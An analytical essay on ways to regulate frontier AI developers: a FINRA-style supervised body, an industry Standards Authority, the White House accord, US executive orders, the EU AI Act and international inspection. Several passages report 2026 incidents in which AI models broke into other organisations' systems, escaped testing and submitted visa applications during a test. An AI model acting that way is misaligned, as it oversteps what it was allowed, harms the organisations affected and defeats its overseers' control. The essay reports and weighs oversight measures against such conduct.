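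Outside inspection mattered too. Without it, a chemical company that neglected the codes could give itself a good report, and other members would not know they had reason to complain. Expulsion also affects which companies join. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash, 2003) compares four trade-association programmes. The forestry programme, which expelled companies that did not comply, did not attract the worst polluters, but Responsible Care did. The lawsuits over groundwater near Los Angeles likewise changed what pumpers could expect if they refused to cooperate.

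In the 1980s most nuclear utilities were the only supplier in their area, so a manager who told another utility how to avoid an accident was not helping a competitor. AI developers lack that advantage because, like brokers, they compete for the same customers. FINRA can still make brokers follow common rules because none of them can escape the rules by leaving FINRA.

### A supervised body for AI developers

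In an April 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, Thomas, a Harvard law student, proposes a version of FINRA for AI. Congress would create a new supervising agency and require companies above certain thresholds for compute, revenue and research spending to join a self-regulatory organisation. The agency would give that role to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing association. All the major American developers except xAI already belonged to it at the time.

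Each company would have a seat on the Forum's board, alongside independent directors the agency had approved. Company staff could serve on the committees that wrote the audit rules. Members' fees would cover all of the Forum's costs, so it could offer salaries that a government agency cannot match. The agency would make the final decisions on rules and penalties, partly because the Constitution does not let Congress give government powers to a private body that no public official controls.

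Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set level on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Its developer would have to run further tests and send in the results. If the results were poor, the Forum could require changes or block the release. If the developer released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend it and impose a fine with the force of federal law. The supervising agency could sue if the Forum did nothing. In an extreme case, the developer could lose the right to operate.

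Thomas argues that other proposals come to resemble his own once their designers work out the details. One would protect companies from some lawsuits if they joined a government-certified private body. If one member had a serious safety failure, the body could lose its certificate and every member its protection, so the law would make the members hostages of each other. But a body with only a few members might not put much pressure on any of them, and Thomas thinks fixing this would turn the body into something close to a self-regulatory organisation.

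Compulsory membership would prevent developers from staying out, at least within the United States. Thomas goes further and says that no developer would be at a disadvantage for investing in safety, because all of them would face the same standard. But American developers could still be at a disadvantage to Chinese rivals, which would not face that standard.

FINRA is also less reassuring as a model for punishing very large companies. Thomas expects an AI version to have perhaps a dozen members, which would make it harder for a fraud to go unnoticed. But when FINRA bans a small broker, the customers can move to another of its 3,000 members. A ban on a leading AI developer would cut off a large share of users, probably including parts of the government. Everyone would know this, so the developer might not take the threat seriously. A threat to suspend a single model would be more credible,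 because customers could go back to the previous one.

The proposal also suits limits on release better than limits on compute. Most of the rules Thomas suggests, such as a minimum testing period, concern testing before release. The Forum could in principle adopt a compute cap, but the companies restricted by the cap would sit on the board that voted on it. Independent directors would help only if they had enough votes to win and understood the technology well enough to challenge the developers.

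Thomas calls his plan the most politically viable way to regulate AI. Companies want one federal standard instead of different state laws, and people worried about safety want enforceable rules, so a single law could satisfy both. No such law had passed by December 2026.

### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been working on their own standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before Amodei called for pacing on 12 September. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a body modelled on FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from the testing body that Hassabis had proposed in July. He expected the industry to provide most of the money,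 because the tests would need a lot of compute and highly paid experts.

Most other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in late September that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), who had not independently verified the report, wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch.

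*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) gives the fullest account of the reported plan. The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out the promises they have already made. That could be valuable even if the Authority never punished anyone, because outsiders found many of the developers' safety frameworks too vague to check.

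The working group had not decided whether the Authority would run tests itself. CAISI already tests some models for the federal government, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to do enough testing. The group had not settled the rules for membership either. It did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models. They could face the standards later if their models became capable enough, but until then the Authority would have no influence over the companies most likely to give customers an alternative if its members held back.

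This early plan copies FINRA's private management but not the law behind it. A broker that leaves FINRA has to stop trading, while a developer that left the Authority could apparently carry on. Stan notes that the Authority's enforcement powers have not been set out. The Authority might still gain some leverage through its certificates, as INPO did through insurance. If insurers or large customers insisted on an audit from a certified firm, a developer would lose business by leaving.

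The companies had originally hoped for a body with federal oversight, and officials drafted an executive order to create one. 李 reports that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. With a backstop, the government instead promises to act if the industry fails to agree.

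Smaller companies have different objections. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to the largest companies writing them. The Nasdaq scandal shows that this fear is reasonable. It happened despite a federal supervisor, which the Authority would not have.

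### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of control, in wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
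2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer covers training as well as release, so it could catch dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model, such as the one behind the attack on Hugging Face. But the accord lets each company choose its own auditor and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, sets no common method of testing, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Whether a company passes could therefore depend on how strict its audit is.

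None of the four layers limits how much compute a company may use or when it may release a model. The accord is also voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

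The following week Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge of a task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It took its first "action" after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

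On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. CNA (2026) gives them from the White House's statement:

| Due by | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
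| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. If Meta had no auditor on 1 January, for instance, it would have missed one. Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside evaluators, so hiring an auditor should be easier for them than for a company that doesn't. But hiring an auditor on time reveals little about what the auditor will see, and the White House announced no penalty for being late.

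### Whether the threat is real

| | Supervised body in Thomas's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can expel a member? | The body, which can ban it from operating | Not decided publicly | Nobody |
| Who can fine it? | The body, subject to the agency | Not decided publicly | Nobody |
| Who can stop a model? | The body, or the agency through a lawsuit | Not decided publicly | The company itself |
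| What could the government do if the arrangement failed? | Overrule the body or sue a member | Propose new regulation | Propose new regulation |

Proposing new regulation is a weak threat from an administration that has shown so little interest in it. In September, Trump dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes". The government reviews some advanced models before release under a framework it finished in the summer, but Semafor's *white house silent on public release of its ai framework* describes these reviews as voluntary. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but it doesn't specify what would make the government do so. A company that broke its promises would have no particular reason to expect a new law in response.

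The task force may have more influence than the accord's wording suggests. The FTC can already sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has done so when companies broke public promises about privacy. A developer that advertised independent audits but kept its auditor away from its most dangerous models might face a similar case. The FTC's chairman, who is "deeply suspicious" of the developers' request for an antitrust exemption according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), might be willing to bring such a case. But the FTC could not use this power against a developer that openly left the accord and resumed racing, because that developer would not have deceived anyone.

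The threat could also become stronger without any change in the companies' agreements. After Three Mile Island, utilities believed that another accident might end their industry, and a serious AI accident could have the same effect on developers. The attack on Hugging Face and the other break-ins of 2026 may have had a milder effect of this kind, since both the accord and the talks about a standards body followed them. But developers might relax again after a year without an incident.

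Lawmakers could make the threat credible by deciding now what will happen if self-regulation fails. For example, a law could let the Standards Authority set the rules for outside testing, but automatically give that job to a federal agency if any leading developer was still refusing the tests on 1 January 2028. Developers would not have to guess whether a future Congress would act, and each would have a reason to get the others to accept testing before the deadline. They would also know they could keep their own system if it worked. Congress would have to define failure precisely enough that a token test would not satisfy the law. Industry lobbyists would also have until 2028 to try to get the deadline moved.

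## A public authority over developers, and how it could fail

A threat to hand testing to a federal agency would worry developers only if some agency could do the testing. Governments could create such an authority at the national, regional or international level. The European Union has gone furthest toward creating one, while the US government still relies mostly on voluntary cooperation from developers.

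### A national agency

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei outlines a US law with five parts. As Common Dreams and WPXI summarise them:

1. Developers would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using one internally.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test models, and officials could block unsafe ones.
3. Embedded evaluators would have employee-like access to every developer.
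4. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a better one.
5. Officials would block models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The fourth part is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A qualified agency could extend the wait. AI already speeds up AI research considerably, and METR estimated that it accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the recent increase in Anthropic's pace.

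Suppose each model helps build the next one in half the time. If the first successor takes 120 days, the next takes 60, then 30, then 15, and the whole series would fit into 240 days however many models it contained. If every model had to wait 60 days before helping, there could be at most six successive generations a year, or four with a 90-day wait. But the law would not limit how much better each generation was than the last. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI similarly argues in Common Dreams that progress could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's rules.

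Which models the wait covered would also affect who gained from it. Anthropic's own 14-day rule applies only to models that advance the frontier. Suppose a law copied that wording with a 60-day wait, and the leading developer finished a model on 1 January. It could use the model for research from 2 March. A rival that finished an equally good model on 1 March would not have advanced the frontier, so it could start using its model that day, and the leader would lose its two-month advantage. If the rival also had to wait, it could not start until 30 April, and the leader would keep its advantage.

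Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter rules than the federal law. He also says obeying that law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, though he would let federal law override the states on more ordinary matters such as content labels.

The present federal arrangement is much weaker. In May 2026 Trump refused to sign an executive order, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, and on 2 June he signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. The director of the National Security Agency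 (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Trump's AI order lets the government review a covered model for up to 30 days before its release, but only if the developer agrees, as O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). The order rules out any "mandatory licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer could therefore skip the review or release a model that had done badly in it. The review also concerns cyberattacks, so it might not reveal that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

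States have filled part of the gap. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois has an audit law. These laws make it easier to see what developers are doing, but they do not limit how fast the industry moves.

### A regional regulator

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has enforced these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The earlier example of 50,000 chips running for 90 days would use 16 times as many. Passing this threshold gives the developer extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the model's risks, but the Act does not limit how much compute a developer can use.

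The European Commission can increase the pressure on a developer in steps. *Article 91* lets it request documents. If these are not enough, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the source code. *Article 93* then lets it ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This last option combines self-governance with public authority, because the developer writes the commitments but can't abandon them at will once they are binding.

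A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. For OpenAI, 3 percent of 2025 turnover would be just under €400 million, according to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*.

The AI Office started using its powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models already on sale. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

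In September a Commission spokesman said the EU could recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's incidents in which their models broke into other organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent the requests because it considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. ZDFheute reports that bans are possible but not currently under discussion in Brussels.

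It is unclear how far these powers apply before a model goes on sale. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluation before release among the new powers, but some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the EU will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, the rules cover an internal model only after its developer has failed to contain it. A developer could also keep a model in-house and use it to build better ones without placing anything on the European market.

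### An international body

An international inspectorate would let companies and countries keep training their own models but check that they stayed within agreed limits. A joint laboratory would bring the most advanced training into a single project run by several governments. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever mentioned both possibilities in their 2023 essay on superintelligence.

The usual model for an inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. But Iraq hid a weapons programme from it before 1991, while inspectors were visiting the sites Iraq had declared. The agency later gained wider rights to look for undeclared sites, but only in countries that accepted them. It also cannot punish violations itself, and refers them to the United Nations Security Council. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002,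 announced its withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

The precedent for a joint laboratory is less encouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was in place. The leading country in AI would face the same demand to give up its advantage before it could be sure the others would comply.

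| | Inspectorate | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the most advanced models? | Companies or national projects | The laboratory |
| What must each country accept? | Foreign inspectors in its data centres | The end of its own frontier projects |
| How could a country cheat? | By hiding a training run | By hiding a rival project |
| What happens if the arrangement collapses? | Each country still has its own chips and staff | The host country may be able to seize the chips and models |

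A laboratory would remove the rivalry among its members, which an inspectorate would leave in place. But the laboratory would still need inspectors to check that no member was building a rival model elsewhere. An inspectorate is therefore the more practical first step, and countries could set up a laboratory later if the inspections worked.

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the reporting channel. It could help one country find out that an attack from the other was an accident, which would reduce the risk of a dangerous overreaction. But it does not let either country inspect the other's data centres.

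### The case for an authority

The case for a public authority rests on four premises:

1. It can bind developers that would refuse to join a voluntary agreement.
2. It can make them open their records and models to inspectors.
3. It can punish them by more than they would gain from cheating.
4. It answers to people outside the industry, who would suffer most of the harm from a disaster.

If all four hold, an authority could sustain a stricter limit than the developers would choose. Existing laws provide some evidence on each.

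Google seems to need binding limits more than Anthropic does. The day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). According to Freedom Bunker, Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. The US order binds nobody, so it cannot stop a company that wants to keep going. The AI Act binds any developer that sells in Europe, but mainly once a model is on the market.

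Voluntary inspection has left important gaps. Freedom Bunker reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative about the company's faster pace. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run it delayed, so outsiders cannot check the delay. In Europe, by contrast, the AI Office's legal powers allowed it to request more when it found the companies' voluntary disclosures inadequate. Under Illinois's audit law, a developer is likewise not entirely free to decide whether to admit an auditor.

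The law can also make a company's own statements more believable. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. For that reason Tech Trenches, though scornful of the announcement, believes Anthropic did delay something. A regulator could do the same for training limits by requiring executives to certify each run under penalty of law.

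Existing fines look too small to deter frontier developers. If the EU had a one-in-four chance of catching a violation, a €400 million fine would be an expected loss of €100 million. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a November share sale, so a developer that thought a violation would protect its position at the frontier could treat the fine as a business expense. California's maximum is even smaller, at $1 million per violation. The power to keep a model out of a large market is a much stronger threat, because the developer would lose the revenue that the violation was meant to protect.

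A public authority can itself be secretive. Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, criticises the June order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) for keeping the government's test classified and requiring no unclassified report to Congress. Researchers and journalists cannot find out how high the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. She adds that, within days of the order, the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Drug regulators, by contrast, publish their approval criteria and keep records that courts can examine.

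The first two premises are true of some existing laws, and the other two depend on how lawmakers design the authority. No government has passed a law that combines Europe's power to demand evidence with Amodei's power to block training, though such a law would come closest to meeting all four.

### Capture by the companies

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Sacks sees the request for an antitrust exemption as a pretext for a cartel. He also argues that Amodei should not be running Anthropic if he really believes frontier AI could end humanity. This argument is about Amodei's consistency, and a waiting period could slow a dangerous race even if its proposer was a hypocrite.

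Like other critics of the exemption, The American Conservative argues that a common slowdown would save the leading developers money. It adds that small companies would struggle to pay for compliance, and that the government would become so dependent on its AI suppliers that it would protect them from failure.

The article compares Amodei's plan with two older ones. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high among firms with at least 50 employees. His plan helped inspire the National Recovery Administration, which let industries write their own codes. Earlier, railway companies trying to keep prices up lobbied for a rule requiring all railways to publish their rates. The rule helped the cartel hold together by exposing any company that secretly offered a discount.

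The railway comparison is good because inspection makes any agreement between rivals easier to keep, including one that hurts customers. But the inspectors would need to see training runs and security tests, and a law could forbid them from collecting or sharing prices. The Swope comparison is weaker because a threshold that exempts small firms spares them the cost of compliance until they grow, though it could still discourage a company about to join the leaders. An agency could reduce that problem by paying for the tests itself, or by charging developers according to how much compute they use.

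Other critics fear that capture would make the rules too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn, in an essay that Common Dreams quotes, that companies might continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they posed an imminent threat of catastrophic harm. Amodei now promises to make passing his five principles a top priority. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei's essay describes and then ask Anthropic whether it supports it.

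Both kinds of critic could be right about the same law if it required paperwork that only large companies could afford but left those companies free to train whatever they liked. The large companies would then face less competition. This outcome would be easier to detect with public criteria, open records, and rules against officials moving straight into jobs at the companies they had inspected.

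Self-governance does not avoid the problem of regulatory capture, because developers that write their own rules already have the control that capture would give them. The two systems should be compared by whether outsiders can correct bad rules. Voters can replace the lawmakers who oversee an agency, but they have no vote on the board of an industry body.

### Knowledge and speed

Government inspectors may understand less about a model than the people who built it. Harshvardhan Pandit, an AI researcher, told ZDFheute that the relevant department of the EU's AI Office needs far more staff and technical expertise. The Commission has tried to make up for this with outside help from a lead scientific adviser, who supports testing, and a panel of scientific experts that includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. An authority could also give legal powers to a private evaluator such as METR.

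A deeper difficulty, which Westover and Sheffield raise, is that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model might pose in the future, so even an agency with excellent staff might approve a dangerous one. But an industry body would face the same difficulty, and its members would have a financial reason to give a model the benefit of the doubt. The objection counts against judging models one at a time, whoever does it. A compute cap or a fixed waiting period needs less judgement, because inspectors only have to check numbers and dates.

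A public authority could act too slowly to hold developers to limits. ZDFheute says that EU enforcement procedures usually take months or even years, and frontier developers can release several models in that time. The EU's enforcement powers also took effect two years after the law was adopted. Amodei accepts that legislation may be too slow. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should therefore work together on standards in the meantime.

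The harm a slow agency does depends on what developers may do while they wait. If an investigation takes a year and the model stays on sale, the public bears the risk for that year. If the developer needs approval before release and approval takes a year, it loses a year of sales and will press the government to hire more inspectors. The American review fits neither case, because it is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days. A fixed waiting period that officials can extend is a middle option, since the developer has to wait automatically but can go ahead when the period ends unless officials act first.

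Governments can also act quickly in what they see as an emergency. ZDFheute reports that the United States briefly stopped exports of some advanced models in 2026. That power is useful in a crisis, but an agency that could only make requests or impose emergency bans would be poorly equipped to manage a limit lasting years.

### Reversal and territory

A new government can repeal the last one's rules. Trump repealed many of President Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to office. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the June order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". That order is also a presidential decision, so the next president could cancel it just as easily.

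A law passed by Congress would be harder to reverse, because repealing it would take another vote of Congress. Letting states set stricter rules would also help, because a state such as California could still enforce its own limit if federal officials stopped enforcing theirs. But a government that dislikes a law can weaken it without repealing it, by cutting the budget of the agency that enforces it. Enforcement can also weaken for reasons outside the law. An EU official told the news agency AFP that the bloc's dependence on the United States affects how it enforces its AI rules.

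Voluntary commitments are even easier to reverse. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without asking anyone's permission. A president who wanted to repeal a waiting period would have to persuade Congress in public, so a developer planning a months-long training run could rely on such a law more than on a rival's policy.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, but an American slowdown might slow them too, because they depend on the US frontier. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to restrain China, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

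Europe has the opposite problem, with a strong law but few frontier developers of its own. The EU's cybersecurity agency tests the most important models itself, but had to wait months for access because of the American export stop, ZDFheute reports. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. Europe can still require inspection before developers serve its customers, and a developer that wants those customers will probably cooperate. But *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far Europe's powers extend when models escape from tests. The EU would need the American government's help to control training in California.

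### Too much power in one place

An authority that could stop any training run would have great power over companies and, through them, over everyone who used their models. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could shut it down. A government could use a safety rule to punish a company it disliked, or to keep the most powerful models for itself.

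The American arrangement gives this worry some basis. Under the June order, the head of the NSA decides which models count as covered, and the government helps decide which "trusted partners" get early access to them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called this much discretion a "dangerous precedent" and said officials could use it against a company they were fighting. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over a contract, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had boasted online of expelling the company from his department.

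Lawmakers could reduce the danger by splitting the work. One agency could set the compute limit in public, another could inspect, and a court could hear appeals before any long ban took effect. An emergency order could expire after, say, 30 days unless a judge renewed it. The law could also require the limits to apply to the government's own projects, since the military would otherwise be free to build what private developers could not. These protections would slow the authority down, which matters more when a model is already attacking other companies' systems than when the authority is enforcing a compute cap that developers know about months in advance.

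Leaving the decision to the developers also concentrates power in a few unelected executives. An agency adds a second group who can say no. The danger of concentrated power is greatest when one institution both builds the most advanced models and decides who else may build them, as a joint laboratory with a monopoly would.

### Whether to have a single international body

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp ask whether the world needs one organisation for AI or can manage with many. They look for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and arms-control agreements.

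They see two main advantages in centralisation. A single body can have more political power, as the World Trade Organization does. Countries negotiating environmental treaties have sometimes avoided strong measures because they feared conflicting with its rules. A single body can also be more efficient, because governments with few diplomats cannot follow dozens of separate negotiations.

Cihon and colleagues, however, warn that large institutions are slow and hard to repair. In 1947, about 20 countries took eight months to agree on a tariff cut averaging 26 percent. In the trade round that began in 1986, about 125 participants took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 percent. Cihon and colleagues also describe a conflict between strict rules and wide membership, since the countries that a strict rule would restrict most are the most likely to stay out.

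Other effects depend on the design. When several bodies cover the same subject, countries can take an issue to whichever suits them, a practice called forum shopping. This can help a powerful country avoid a rule, but can also let other countries get around a body that is blocking progress. Separate bodies may also work against each other unless they coordinate. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than having many bodies. They expected governance to remain fragmented for the time being.

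That expectation has proved right. Six years later, there is an EU law, a voluntary American review, separate state laws and a dialogue between Washington and Beijing. Because governments do not coordinate, one government's export stop delayed another's safety tests. Strict limits also still conflict with wide membership, since the dialogue that China and the United States have joined restricts neither of them.

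The efficiency argument matters less for frontier AI than for AI in general. A handful of companies in two countries do most of the training that a limit would restrict. An inspectorate could therefore start with those two governments and add others later, which would avoid much of the delay that came with 125 participants. It would also meet the condition that its issues be coherent if it checked only the largest training runs, but not if it covered copyright, jobs and military AI too.

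The warning about locking in a bad design matters more now that the technology changes so quickly. A treaty signed in early 2024 that capped only pre-training compute, for example, would already be badly out of date. An inspectorate would therefore need authority to update what it counts without a new treaty each time. That is more power than governments usually give an international body, so they would probably want a way to overrule it.
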